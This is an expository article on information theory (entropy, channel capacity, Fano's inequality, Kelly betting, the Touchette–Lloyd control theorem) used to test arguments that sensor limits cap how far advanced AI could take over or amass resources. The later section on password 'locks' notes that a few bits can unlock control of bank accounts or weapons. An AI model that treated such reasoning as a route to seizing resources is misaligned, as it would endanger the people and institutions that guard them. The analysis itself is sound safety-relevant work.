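# Information-theoretic limits on what AI agents can extract from their environment

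## Basic ideas: bits, channels and agents

Information theory is the branch of mathematics concerned with measuring information and finding the limits on storing, sending and using it. It began in 1948 with Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, a paper about telegraphs, telephones and television. Engineers wanted to know how much information a noisy line could carry, and Shannon found a limit that holds for every possible design of transmitter and receiver. Later researchers asked the same kind of question about agents, meaning people, animals, robots and computer programs that observe their surroundings and act on them. They wanted to know how well an agent can predict, control or profit from its surroundings when it can observe only a limited amount of information about them.

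Some writers now use information-theoretic limits to argue about what advanced AI can achieve. In its simplest form, the argument is that an agent needs information about its surroundings to get what it wants, but its sensors supply a limited amount per second, and thinking cannot increase that amount. These writers conclude that no agent with those sensors, however intelligent, can pass a certain level of achievement, and that taking over the world or amassing resources far beyond human reach lies above that level. A *ceiling argument* is any argument that some limit keeps every agent, however intelligent, below a stated level of achievement. Evaluating such an argument requires a few definitions.

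### Bits and entropy

Shannon treated a message as one choice from a set of possible messages. The information in a message depends only on how many possible messages there are and how probable each one is, not on what it means. The unit of information is the *bit*, which is the amount gained by learning the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely, such as whether a fair coin landed heads.

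A lock with five up-or-down switches has 32 possible settings. Suppose its owner chose one at random, with all 32 equally likely. Five yes-or-no questions, one per switch, are enough to find it, so the setting carries five bits of information. Shannon made the same count for a teletype machine with 32 symbols. In general, a choice among N equally likely possibilities carries log₂ N bits, so doubling N adds one bit.

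When some outcomes are likelier than others, the measure is *entropy*, the average number of bits needed to specify an uncertain outcome:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of outcome x, and the sum runs over all outcomes. If a bent coin lands heads three times in four, heads carries 0.415 bits and tails, which is less expected, carries 2 bits. The average, weighted by how often each occurs, is 0.81 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin. A good code can therefore record a thousand tosses of the bent coin in about 811 binary digits. Entropy is zero when the outcome is certain and greatest when all outcomes are equally likely.

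### How much one thing reveals about another

An agent rarely sees the thing it cares about directly. It sees a gauge, a photograph or a rumour. *Mutual information* is the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

The last term is the entropy that remains in X, on average, once Y is known. Someone who glimpses two of the five switches reduces their uncertainty from five bits to three, so the glimpse gives them two bits of information. Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero only when the two variables are independent.

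A single observation can mislead an observer or increase their uncertainty, but observations cannot do so on average if the observer draws the right conclusions. *Information Theory*, a graduate textbook (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2023), gives an example in which uncertainty increases. Someone tosses two fair coins, and an observer wants to know whether at least one landed heads. The answer is yes three times in four, so its entropy is 0.81 bits. If the observer learns that the first coin landed tails, the answer depends only on the second coin, and the uncertainty rises to 1 bit. If the first coin landed heads, no uncertainty remains. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore 0.5 bits, and the mutual information between the first coin and the answer is 0.31 bits.

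A *channel* is any link whose output depends, perhaps imperfectly, on its input. Suppose a channel carries a 0 or a 1, each equally likely, and delivers the wrong digit a quarter of the time. Shannon explained why the share of correct digits, three-quarters, overstates the information carried: a receiver who ignored the channel and tossed a coin would get half the digits right while learning nothing. The information carried is the reduction in the receiver's uncertainty. Before each digit arrives, that uncertainty is one bit. Afterwards the odds are three to one that the digit is correct, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty, the same as for a bent coin that lands heads three-quarters of the time. The channel has therefore carried 0.19 bits.

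*Channel capacity* is the greatest rate at which a noisy link can carry information reliably:

C = max I(X;Y)

Capacity is the maximum mutual information over all ways of choosing the inputs. For a binary link that flips each digit with probability e, Polyanskiy and Wu show that equally likely inputs achieve the capacity, which is 1 − h(e), where h(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. At an error rate of one quarter, the capacity is 0.19 bits per use. Even rare errors reduce capacity by more than the fraction of digits that are wrong. In Shannon's example, a line carrying 1,000 digits a second with one error in a hundred delivers 919 bits a second. It loses 81 bits a second, rather than 10, because the receiver doesn't know which digits are wrong.

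Shannon's central theorem is that some code can make errors as rare as one likes at any rate below capacity, but no code can do so at a rate above it. Reliably sending a long series of five-bit lock settings over the link that errs a quarter of the time therefore takes at least 26.5 uses of the link per setting, a figure that better engineering can approach.

One more quantity compares beliefs with facts. The *KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures in bits how far one probability distribution lies from another:

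D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)]

Tishby and Polani, in *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*, describe relative entropy as the average extra code length that results from assuming distribution q when the true distribution is p. Suppose a bent coin lands on one side 75% of the time. Treating it as fair adds 0.19 bits per toss, while treating a fair coin as bent in this way adds 0.21, so the measure is not symmetric. It is infinite if q gives zero probability to an outcome that can happen under p.

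The value 0.19 has appeared twice because mutual information is, in general, the average divergence between a correct believer's beliefs before and after an observation. A digit from the noisy link moves the receiver's belief from even odds to three to one, and the divergence between those two beliefs is 0.19 bits.

### Why thinking adds no information about the world

Most ceiling arguments rest on the *data processing inequality*, the theorem that processing an observation cannot increase its mutual information with the thing observed. Let X be the state of the world, Y an observation of it, and Z anything computed from Y alone. Then

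I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

To prove this, we can write the information that Y and Z together give about X in two ways. It equals I(X;Y) plus whatever Z adds once Y is known, which is zero because Z depends on X only through Y. It also equals I(X;Z) plus whatever Y adds once Z is known, which cannot be negative. So I(X;Z) can be no larger than I(X;Y).

If the output of the link that errs a quarter of the time passes through a second link just like it, the final digit is wrong three times in eight, and the information about the original falls from 0.19 bits to 0.05. A computer in place of the second link could keep all 0.19 bits but could not increase that amount. Sometimes a much shorter summary also keeps all the relevant information. Polyanskiy and Wu note that the number of heads in a series of tosses reveals as much about a coin's bias as the full record.

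The theorem applies only to processing data the agent already has. A second, independent reading of the same digit, with the same error rate, raises the total information from 0.19 to 0.33 bits. To get more information about the world, an agent has to take another reading, look elsewhere or use a better instrument.

### The agent as a loop

The theorems model an agent's interaction with the world as a loop. A sensor gives the agent an observation that depends on the state of the world. The agent combines this observation with its memory to choose an action, which helps determine the world's next state, and the loop repeats. Tishby and Polani draw this as a chain of four repeating variables: world, sensor, memory and action. Information enters the agent only through the sensor and leaves only through the action, however sophisticated the computation in between.

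An agent's observations and actions each form a channel, with a capacity measured in bits. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that an agent is, at a minimum, something that is influenced by past observations and acts to influence future ones. It calls the inward flow of information plasticity and the outward flow empowerment. Earlier researchers had coined the second term for the most information an agent's actions can carry into its later observations. For example, a robot arm that sets a switch the intended way three times in four has an outward channel of about 0.19 bits per action. The paper also proves that the two flows together account for all the information that agent and environment exchange, and that an agent may have to give up some of one to have more of the other.

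In the loop, unlike on a telephone line, the agent's actions change what it sees next. Someone who knows nothing about the five-switch lock can try a setting. The chance of success is one in 32, and the result, open or shut, provides 0.20 bits. After enough tries the lock opens. The data processing inequality holds throughout, because each try brings in a new observation. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, make the corresponding point about learning. The new information a learner stores about its environment cannot exceed the information its data contain about that environment, given what the learner already knew. A learner that acts helps choose its data, so the limit depends on how it explores.

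### Knowledge, control and resources

"Extracting" something from the environment can mean three things. An agent may gain knowledge of a state, as an astronomer does who predicts an eclipse. It may gain control over a state, which the astronomer does not have. Or it may gain resources such as money or energy. The lock example illustrates all three. Knowledge of the correct setting is five bits of information, but opening the door also requires being able to move the switches. The door may have ten dollars or ten million behind it, and the amount does not depend on the number of bits needed to specify the setting.

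The data processing inequality limits knowledge, while a theorem by the physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd limits how much control an agent gains by observing. Takahashi and Hayashi measure knowledge and control separately, each in bits per joule, and warn that a high score for knowledge does not guarantee success at any goal. Qian's *A Mathematical Theory of Value* (2026) generalises older work on gambling to an agent that repeatedly stakes all its resources, so that gains compound. Its theorem states that perceiving the world can raise the growth rate of those resources by at most the mutual information between the world and what the agent perceives.

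Much of what an agent can observe is irrelevant to its goal. *Relevant information* is the part of what an agent knows that changes which action is best. Tishby and Polani point out that all information about the future is useful in the kind of gambling that Qian generalises. In other settings, an agent can usually ignore much of it without doing worse. *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli, 2022) gives the example of a drone that must fly between obstacles. If the obstacles always leave the same gap, the drone can do well with a *blind policy*, a way of acting that does not depend on the state of the environment. If the obstacles move, it needs a *sighted policy*, one that depends on information about the state, and a poor depth sensor can then limit how well it does. The limits that Majumdar and colleagues prove apply to any control program, however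 much computing power it has, but they depend on the task as well as the sensor.

### Three questions for a ceiling argument

People can draw false conclusions from a true theorem. Three questions help to check whether a conclusion goes beyond what the theorem supports.

An argument can rely on a theorem that limits a different quantity from the one the argument is about, and even the person who proved the theorem can make this mistake. Early versions of Qian's paper claimed that when several agents watch the same world, the sum of their growth rates cannot exceed the information they jointly hold. Outside reviewers found a counterexample. If two agents both see the world perfectly and each invests its own money, both grow at the full rate, and the sum is twice the claimed maximum. The bound holds for agents that pool their money and observations and so act as one, and it limits the growth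 of their common fund rather than the sum of their growth rates when they invest separately.

A theorem's limit is guaranteed to apply to an agent only if the theorem's assumptions hold for that agent. Qian's theorem covers goals where each additional unit of resource brings some progress, but a little less than the unit before. It does not cover all-or-nothing goals, such as opening a lock with five switches, where setting four correctly achieves nothing. Classical information theory also assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) think this assumption matters a great deal for AI. They cite AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of board games and became better than any human by playing against itself. By the classical measures it learned almost nothing, because the rules already determine everything about the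 game.

A *binding limit* is one that an agent would reach before it achieved its goal. A reusable memory must release a minimum amount of heat for every bit it takes in. Takahashi and Hayashi calculate that this allows about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule at room temperature, or 7 × 10²¹ bits per second on the 20 watts that a human brain uses. Present hardware is so far from this limit that a machine would reach almost any other limit first. Whether the drone's depth sensor is a binding limit depends on where the obstacles are and how many collisions its owner will accept.

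## Proofs about prediction, betting and reward

We can derive a limit on an agent's performance from a limit on its information only if a theorem relates the two. Such theorems exist for guessing, for betting and for any task with a numerical score. Each gives a valid upper bound, but the bound is exact for some sources of information and millions of times too high for others, because a bit's usefulness depends on which bit it is and what the agent can do with it.

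### Guessing

Robert Fano, one of the first information theorists, proved that an observer who remains uncertain must sometimes guess wrong. His inequality gives the minimum error rate. Suppose X has N possible values, and an observer sees Y and then names one value. If the guess is wrong with probability e, then

H(X|Y) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(N − 1)

where h(e) is again the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. The proof counts the bits that a helper would need to tell the observer the right answer after the guess. The helper first reports whether the guess was right, which takes at most h(e) bits on average. If it was right, the helper can stop. If it was wrong, the answer is one of the N − 1 other values, and naming it takes at most log₂(N − 1) bits. The total cannot be smaller than the uncertainty the observer had before the helper spoke, which is the left-hand side.

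The lock has five switches and 32 equally likely settings, so an observer who has two bits of information about the setting has three bits of uncertainty left. By the inequality, this observer will guess the setting wrong at least 41% of the time on average. Guessing right 99% of the time requires at least 4.87 of the five bits.

Whether an observer can reach 59% depends on what their two bits reveal. An informer might name a complete setting, giving the correct one 59% of the time and otherwise one of the other 31 at random. That tip supplies two bits, and an observer who follows it reaches the limit exactly. Seeing two switches also supplies two bits, but it leaves eight equally likely settings, so the best guess is right 12.5% of the time.

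The difference between the minimum error rate given by Fano's inequality and the true error rate grows with the size of the secret. In *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, Geoffrey Smith (2009) studied how much computer programs reveal about secret data. In one example, a program prints the last five bits of a random 32-bit number, so the attacker still lacks 27 bits. A simplified form of Fano's inequality, e ≥ (H(X|Y) − 1)/log₂(N − 1), gives a minimum error rate of 81%. The true error rate is 99.99999925%, since the attacker has one chance in 134 million of guessing the number. Smith also showed that no inequality of the same kind can be much better, because Fano's limit is almost exact for other programs.

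Often an agent needs only a close estimate, for example of tomorrow's price. If the unknown quantity follows a bell curve with variance σ², the fewest bits that allow an average squared error of D are

R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D)

so each halving of the squared error costs another half-bit, as Bhandari (2026), in *Choice at Finite Capacity*, points out. If a price typically strays $10 from its average, estimating it with a typical error of $1 takes at least 3.3 bits, and an error of ten cents takes 6.6. Bhandari uses this formula in a model of a consumer, human or machine, whose choices can depend on only a limited number of bits. With no bits to spend, the consumer follows a default habit. As the number grows, the consumer picks better options more often, and with unlimited bits always picks the best.

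### Betting

John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, found a case in which every bit has the same value. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries the results of baseball games before the bookmaker hears them. The two teams are equally matched and the bookmaker offers even money, so a winning dollar returns two. If the wire is error-free, the gambler should stake everything on each game, and each one-bit result doubles his money.

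If the wire is right with probability q and wrong with probability p, staking everything still gives the highest average wealth, but a single wrong tip loses the gambler all his money. With tips that are right 75% of the time, his average wealth after 100 games would be 4 × 10¹⁷ times his starting sum. That average comes from the case where all 100 tips are right, which is the only way he would have any money left and has a probability of about 3 in 10 trillion.

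Kelly therefore had the gambler stake a fixed fraction f of whatever he owns. A win multiplies his wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f, so in the long run his wealth grows by

G = q log₂(1 + f) + p log₂(1 − f)

doublings per bet. Setting the slope of G to zero gives q/(1 + f) = p/(1 − f), and hence f = q − p. At that stake,

G = 1 + q log₂ q + p log₂ p = 1 − h(p)

which is exactly the number of bits that each tip carries.

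With a tip that is right 75% of the time, the gambler should stake half his money, and he gains 0.19 bits per bet. In 100 bets he will typically win 75 and lose 25, which multiplies his wealth by 1.5⁷⁵ × 0.5²⁵, or about 480,000. Luck can change this factor greatly, to about 2,000 with 70 wins or about 117 million with 80. With the same tips, a gambler who stakes a quarter of his money each time typically ends with 14,000 times his starting sum, and one who stakes nine-tenths typically ends with less than a ten-thousandth of it.

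Kelly then proved the result for events with any number of outcomes. Let the odds be fair, so that a dollar on an outcome with probability p(x) returns 1/p(x) dollars. After receiving tip y, the gambler puts a share a(x|y) of his wealth on each outcome x. His growth rate is the average of log₂[a(x|y)/p(x)], which we can rewrite as

G = I(X;Y) − average of D(p(x|y)‖a(x|y))

The last term is the KL divergence between the true probabilities, given the tip, and the gambler's shares. It is never negative, and it is zero only when his shares equal those probabilities. So no division of the money makes his wealth grow faster than the mutual information between the tip and the outcome.

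When the odds are wrong, total growth can exceed that amount because the gambler also profits from the bookmaker's mistake. The tip itself still adds exactly I(X;Y), as long as the bookmaker takes no cut. For example, if a coin lands heads 75% of the time and the bookmaker pays even money, a gambler who knows the coin's bias can grow his wealth by 0.19 bits per toss without any tip. A perfect tip adds another 0.81 bits, for a total of 1 bit, which means his wealth doubles with each toss.

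### From horse races to investment

Barron and Cover (1988), in *A Bound on the Financial Value of Information*, extended Kelly's result to investment in general. Their investor divides a sum among any number of assets at the start of each period and can redivide it at the start of the next. If X stands for the returns on the assets, Y for some side information, and Δ for the increase in growth rate that Y makes possible, then

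0 ≤ Δ ≤ I(X;Y)

Each bit of side information can therefore at most double the investor's wealth per period, compared with what it would have been.

Barron and Cover proved this by bounding the growth an investor loses by acting on a wrong belief. Suppose returns follow a distribution F, but an investor believes they follow G and picks the best portfolio for G. If G were true, the expected ratio of any other portfolio's final wealth to this one's would be at most one. Another portfolio can therefore outgrow it only to the extent that F differs from G, and the lost growth is at most D(F‖G). An investor without the side information Y has such a wrong belief, because the true distribution given Y differs from the one this investor uses. The average divergence between the two is I(X;Y), so the average growth lost is at most I(X;Y).

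In Kelly's races the gambler gains the full amount, but Barron and Cover give a case in which he would gain nothing. One asset always returns the money invested, and the other falls to either half or three-quarters of its price with equal probability. Knowing in advance which fall will happen provides one bit of information but earns him no money, because he shouldn't buy the second asset in either case.

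The theorem limits only the increase due to side information. An investor whose assets double every month doubles their wealth without any side information. The theorem also takes as given the returns available to someone who knows how to build a profitable factory.

### What the 480,000-fold figure assumes

Kelly wrote that the gambler must be able to reinvest his profits and vary how much he bets. Kelly imagined a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. If his tips are right 75% of the time, he profits by an average of 50 cents a week, or $50 in 100 weeks. Over those weeks he receives the same 19 bits of information as the gambler who typically turns one dollar into $480,000 by reinvesting.

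The calculation also requires odds that stay fixed however much the gambler bets. Kelly observed that in pool betting, extra money on an outcome lowers its odds, and he thought stock markets probably work the same way. A well-informed trader who keeps buying an underpriced share pushes its price towards the correct value, and the opportunity disappears.

The gambler also needs someone to take the other side of each bet. If he starts with $1,000, the bet after 100 rounds is typically about $240 million. After 200 rounds he would own about $230 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year. The people losing three bets in four to him would have run out of money or stopped betting long before then.

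Even a modest fee greatly reduces growth. If a winning dollar returns $1.80 instead of $2, the best stake falls to 44% of wealth, and typical growth over 100 bets falls from 480,000-fold to about 3,400-fold. If a winning dollar returns $1.33 or less, the tip is worthless.

Finally, the gambler needs many similar bets with independent errors. If all 100 tips come from one model of the economy and that model is wrong, the tips can all be wrong at once. Some of the most important events, such as a particular war, happen only once.

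These conditions all reduce what a bettor can earn, so Kelly's limit on the value of a tip still holds as a maximum. Real markets stop an informed bettor well before this limit, because they run out of people willing to take the other side of the bet. The proof does not cover an agent that can change the outcome, as a player in the baseball game could. It also does not show whether any AI system has tips this good, which would have to be measured.

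### Tasks with a score

Majumdar and colleagues proved a limit that applies to any task with a reward between 0 and 1. For a single decision, it depends on two numbers. One is I, the mutual information between the sensor's reading and the state of the world. The other is R₀, the highest expected reward that any blind policy can achieve. If r is the expected reward of the best sighted policy, then

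d(r‖R₀) ≤ I

where d(r‖R₀) is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability r and one that lands heads with probability R₀. The largest r that satisfies this inequality is the cap.

The proof compares the real task with one in which someone shuffles the sensor's readings among many runs, making them independent of the state. No policy can do better than R₀ on the shuffled task. The KL divergence between the real and shuffled joint distributions of state and reading is exactly I bits. By the data processing inequality, the distribution of anything computed from the state and the reading, including the reward, can differ between the two tasks by a KL divergence of at most I bits.

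For the five-switch lock, R₀ is 1/32, and a sensor that supplies two bits gives a cap of 59%, the same as Fano's inequality. For calling a fair coin with a 0.19-bit tip, the cap is 75%, which the gambler reaches by using the tip. But if a blind policy succeeds 90% of the time, the cap with 0.19 bits is 100%, so the theorem rules out no success rate. In general, it rules out certain success only when I is less than log₂(1/R₀). For a goal that a blind policy reaches one time in a thousand, certain success requires at least about ten bits. A ceiling argument therefore needs estimates of both how well an agent could do blind and what it can observe.

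For tasks with several steps, Majumdar and colleagues calculate the cap for the final step first and then work backwards, counting the cap on later rewards as part of what each earlier action can earn. Their program has to examine every possible sequence of actions, so the amount of computation rises steeply with the length of the task. They also found that other measures of distance between distributions can replace the KL divergence and give equally valid caps. Which measure gave the lowest cap depended on the level of sensor noise.

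The method was tested in three simulated tasks. In the first, a robot starts somewhere in a row of squares with lava at one end and must reach a goal square, using a noisy estimate of its position. Over five steps, it earns 1 for each step at the goal, 0 in the lava and 0.1 elsewhere. The robot can do well without the sensor, because moving left once and then right twice reaches the goal from any starting square. This earns an average reward of 3.425. For a sensor that provides no information, the method gave a cap of 3.5, which is 0.075 higher. That gap is about 2% of the reward, and about a ninth of the 0.675 that a perfect sensor would add by raising the reward to 4.1.

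The second task was to catch a falling ball. The robot can't know in advance whether the ball will drift left or right, so no blind policy works well. A standard controller's reward stayed below the cap at every noise level and fell as the cap fell. With a noiseless sensor, the same controller earned more than the cap for a sensor at noise scale 1, which proves that no program could make up for that much noise.

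In the third task, a robot received one reading from a depth sensor and then chose one of ten paths through six randomly placed pillars. Its reward was the probability of avoiding a collision. With a sensor that measures distance along five rays, the cap on any program's reward was 0.79, with 95% confidence. A neural network with a 50-ray sensor achieved about 0.86. Similarly, a network using a sensor with a range of 1.5 metres exceeded the cap for a sensor with a range of 0.9 metres.

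The limits in these tests hold only for the tasks as the researchers defined them. The robot in the third test looks once and then commits to a path. A robot that could stop halfway and look again would have a different limit. When a program falls short of its limit, the program may be poor, or the limit may be higher than any program could reach. Majumdar and colleagues could compare the limit with the best possible reward only in the lava task, where an exact solution was available.

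An agent that learns from its own actions can also benefit from having little to find out. Lu and Van Roy (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Confidence Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that repeatedly choose an action, see the result and update their beliefs. They measured regret, which is the reward an agent loses because it does not yet know the best action. For two common learning methods, they proved that total regret over L rounds is at most about

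Γ √(L × I)

where I is the information the agent gains about its environment over all the rounds, and Γ depends on the problem. If the agent does badly in some round, it must be learning a lot, and there is only so much to learn. In one of their examples, the reward depends on ten unknown numbers. If the agent's initial uncertainty about each is as large as the noise in one observation, 1,000 rounds can supply at most about 50 bits about all ten together. The average loss per round then shrinks towards zero as the rounds continue. Unlike the other theorems, this one guarantees a minimum level of performance, and a small I makes the guarantee stronger.

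### Two sensors and one password

Suppose an agent has one try to open a door locked with a random 50-bit password. One sensor displays the whole password half the time and a blank screen the other half. Another always displays only the first 25 bits. Both supply 25 bits of information on average. With the first sensor, the agent opens the door about half the time. With the second, it has to guess the other 25 bits, and its chance of success is 2⁻²⁵, or about one in 34 million.

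Fano's inequality and the theorem of Majumdar and colleagues each give a cap of 52% for both sensors. This cap is nearly exact for the first sensor but about 17 million times too high for the second. No formula that uses only the number of bits and the size of the password could do better, because those numbers are the same for both sensors.

The example follows one by Smith, in which the program that reveals more bits is safer. Both of his programs take a 16-bit secret. The first prints the entire secret if it is a multiple of eight and otherwise prints 1. It reveals 2.17 bits on average, and an attacker can guess the secret correctly at least one time in eight. The second always prints the last three bits, so it reveals 3 bits, but the attacker guesses correctly only one time in 8,192. *Source-level reasoning* (2024) also concludes that an attacker is far more dangerous when they sometimes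 learn the whole secret than when they always learn part of it.

Smith proposed to measure a leak by how much it helps the attacker. His measure is the logarithm of the chance of a correct guess with the observation divided by the chance without it. On this measure the first password sensor leaks 49 bits, since it raises the chance from 2⁻⁵⁰ to about 2⁻¹, and the second leaks 25. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) develops the idea into maximal leakage, which is the logarithm of the greatest factor by which an observation can multiply the chance of guessing anything that depends on the secret. *Lower Bounds on the Bayesian Risk via Information Measures* (2023) gives the formula

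L = log₂ Σ_y max_x p(y|x)

and notes that L is never smaller than the mutual information. For the two password sensors it gives 49 and 25 again.

Even this measure ranks the sensors correctly only if the agent gets one try. If the door allows a million tries a second, the second sensor is more reliable.

| Sensor | Information | Success with one try | Time to open at a million tries a second |
|---|---|---|---|
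| Shows the whole password half the time | 25 bits | About 1 in 2 | At once half the time, otherwise up to 36 years |
| Always shows half of the password | 25 bits | 1 in 34 million | At most 34 seconds |

For a gambler who can bet at even money on each digit of one password after another, the two sensors are worth the same. The first lets him double his money 50 times on about half the passwords, and the second lets him double it 25 times on every password, so both average 25 doublings per password. Kelly's setting is unusual in this respect, and he warned against treating the number of bits as a general measure of value. Some engineers had designed radar detectors to transmit as many bits as possible, which he called unjustified without further analysis.

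### The prize behind the lock

Maximal leakage also limits rewards in general. If no reward is negative, then for a single decision

best sighted reward ≤ 2ᴸ × best blind reward

The proof starts by writing the sighted reward as a sum over possible readings y. Each term is the largest value, over actions a, of Σ_x p(x) p(y|x) r(x,a), where r(x,a) is the reward for action a in state x. Replacing p(y|x) with its greatest value over all states shows that each term is at most that value times the best blind reward. These greatest values add up to 2ᴸ, so the sighted reward is at most 2ᴸ times the best blind reward.

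This inequality limits the ratio between the expected reward with information and the expected reward without it, but it doesn't limit the size of the prize. If $10 million lies behind the five-switch lock, a single blind try is worth $312,500 on average. Knowing the setting makes the try worth the full $10 million, which is 32 times as much. With $10 billion behind the same lock, both amounts are a thousand times larger and the ratio is still 32.

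In 2023, contributors to the forum LessWrong examined a conjecture by John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, that observing n extra bits lets an agent perform at most n extra bits of "optimization". He measured optimization by how much information about the agent's goal ends up in the outcome. The conjecture fails for a link that can carry a million-bit message but delivers it only if the sender also supplies a random 50-bit password. A sender who has to guess the password succeeds so rarely that the link carries about a billionth of a bit per use on average, while a sender who knows it can send a million bits. Observing 50 bits therefore adds about a million bits of optimization. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem about control still holds, because it limits a different quantity, the reduction of entropy.

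*One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (2023), a post by dr_s that grew out of this discussion, examined whether the trick still works in a world where, as the laws of physics require, information is never destroyed. It modelled the world as a long string of bits that changes according to fixed rules. The trick works in this model, and dr_s found no limit to how much influence a single bit can unlock. In practice, though, the agent has to know the rules of the world as well as the password, and depending on those rules, it may need a supply of bits in a known state, which the process uses up.

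One commenter argued that influence depends mainly on this knowledge of the rules. For example, a 40-bit login to the account of a game's richest player gives control over enormous resources, but only to someone who already understands the game. The author agreed that a complete step-by-step description of the rules is always longer than the influence it makes possible. Regular rules, however, have much shorter descriptions. In the author's model, which uses a string of about a million bits, listing every step needed to control 1,000 of them takes 80,000 bits, while a single instruction covering the whole block takes about 90. The laws of nature are regular in this way, and an agent that has learned them once can reuse them for each new system it tries to control. An agent that knows only some of the rules is worse off, because the unknown ones scramble the bits it relies on. In the model,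 its knowledge decays exponentially with time.

Another commenter objected that a switch with two positions offers only two outcomes, and that whoever built the switch did most of the work. This is true of switches, but it doesn't restore the limit. The author accepts that somebody must first build the lock and put something valuable behind it, and people have already done so with bank accounts, safes and nuclear weapons, the post's own examples. Anyone arguing for a ceiling on resources therefore has to consider what such locks already guard and how an agent might get the keys, as well as count the bits a long plan would need.

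## Proofs about control

Several theorems give the least information an agent must have about a system to hold it steady or bring it to a chosen state. For example, a pilot needs information to choose the movement that cancels a gust, whereas a gambler with a tip on a baseball game cannot affect the score. The minimum is often only a few bits, and is zero when one action works in every case.

### Disturbances and responses

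The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described the oldest of these limits in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He presented regulation as a game played on a table in which each row is a possible disturbance, each column is a possible response, and each cell is the resulting outcome. The regulator sees which disturbance has occurred, then picks a response to make the outcome vary as little as possible.

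Suppose no column contains the same outcome twice. Each response then produces a given outcome for only one disturbance, so a regulator with three responses can bring at most three disturbances to the same outcome. With nine disturbances, at least three different outcomes must occur. In general, with r disturbances and c responses, there must be at least r/c outcomes. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. To hold the outcome constant, a regulator needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances.

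The law also has an entropy version. Let D be the disturbance, R the response and E the outcome, and suppose that for any given response the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. Then

H(E) ≥ H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R) = H(D) − I(D;R)

The first step holds because knowing the response cannot increase the average uncertainty about the outcome, and the second step is the assumption. Nine equally likely disturbances carry 3.17 bits, so a regulator whose responses carry one bit about them leaves at least 2.17 bits of uncertainty in the outcome. A regulator that chooses its responses by rolling dice has plenty of variety but removes no uncertainty, because its responses carry no information about the disturbance. Ashby concluded that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a communication channel.

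Ashby stressed that the law is a fact about tables, so no new device or material can overturn it, though a new device can change the table. A tortoise's shell, for example, makes blows and bites of every kind harmless without any information about them, while a fencer without armour has to watch the opponent closely and meet each thrust with the right parry. Ashby extended the law to cover both cases. If a fixed response, such as a shell, already removes K bits of the disturbance, the regulator has K fewer bits to deal with.

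The table also determines how much of the available information is relevant. In one of Ashby's exercises, a butler has whisky, gin and sherry in the cellar and expects one of three guests. Two would accept sherry, and the third would accept gin. If the three are equally likely, the guest's identity carries 1.58 bits, but the butler needs only 0.92 bits to choose between sherry and gin.

### The Touchette–Lloyd theorem

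Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), separated what an agent can do blind from what it can do only by looking. A system starts in state X, the agent takes action A, and the system ends in state X′. Fixed rules, which may include chance, determine X′ from X and A. The agent's achievement is the reduction in entropy, ΔH = H(X) − H(X′). Let B be the largest reduction that any blind policy can achieve from any starting distribution. Then

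ΔH ≤ B + I(X;A)

The first proof relied on the conservation of entropy in closed physical systems. A simpler one appears in Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004). Consider a single action, a. The states in which the agent takes it have their own distribution, with entropy H(X|A=a). On those states the agent does exactly what a blind policy that always takes a would do, so it can lower their entropy by at most B. Averaging over all the actions gives

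H(X′|A) ≥ H(X|A) − B

Someone who does not know which action the agent took is at least as uncertain about the final state, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′|A). Therefore

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ H(X) − H(X|A) + B = I(X;A) + B

The simplest example is a switch that is equally likely to be up or down, with an agent that can either flip it or leave it alone. Neither action lowers the entropy, and tossing a coin to choose between them doesn't help, so B is zero. An agent that sees the switch can always make sure the switch ends up down, using one bit of information to remove one bit of entropy, the most that the theorem allows. If the agent can also press the switch down whatever its position, it can remove the same bit without seeing the switch, so B is one bit.

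An observer can also use the inequality to learn about an agent. If the observer knows how a system responds to actions and sees the system's entropy fall by an amount ΔH greater than B, the agent's actions must carry at least ΔH − B bits about the system's initial state. The observer can conclude this without seeing the actions or knowing how the agent works.

### A game with a five-bit string

In a guessing game, a computer picks one of the 32 five-bit strings at random, and a player enters a string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The player tries to make the entropy of the output as low as possible.

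A player who sees nothing can do no better than to enter 11111 every time. The output is then 00000 in two cases out of 32, and each of the other 30 possible outputs occurs in one case. This lowers the entropy from 5 bits to 4.94. A player who sees the first bit can copy it and fill in the rest with ones, which matches two of the 32 strings instead of one and lowers the entropy to 4.85 bits. Each further bit the player sees doubles the number of strings the player can match.

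| Bits seen | Final entropy | Reduction | Greatest reduction under the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 3 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 4 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

In the last column, B is one bit. A blind player could remove one bit if the computer picked only between 00000 and 11111, because entering 11111 would turn both into 00000.

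The first bit the player sees removes 0.09 bits of entropy and the fifth removes 2.83. The fifth helps more because the player already has the other four, as with the last digit of a combination. Touchette and Lloyd describe each bit of information as improving on blind control by at most one bit. That is true here of the five bits together, which improve on the blind result by 4.94 bits, but not of each bit separately.

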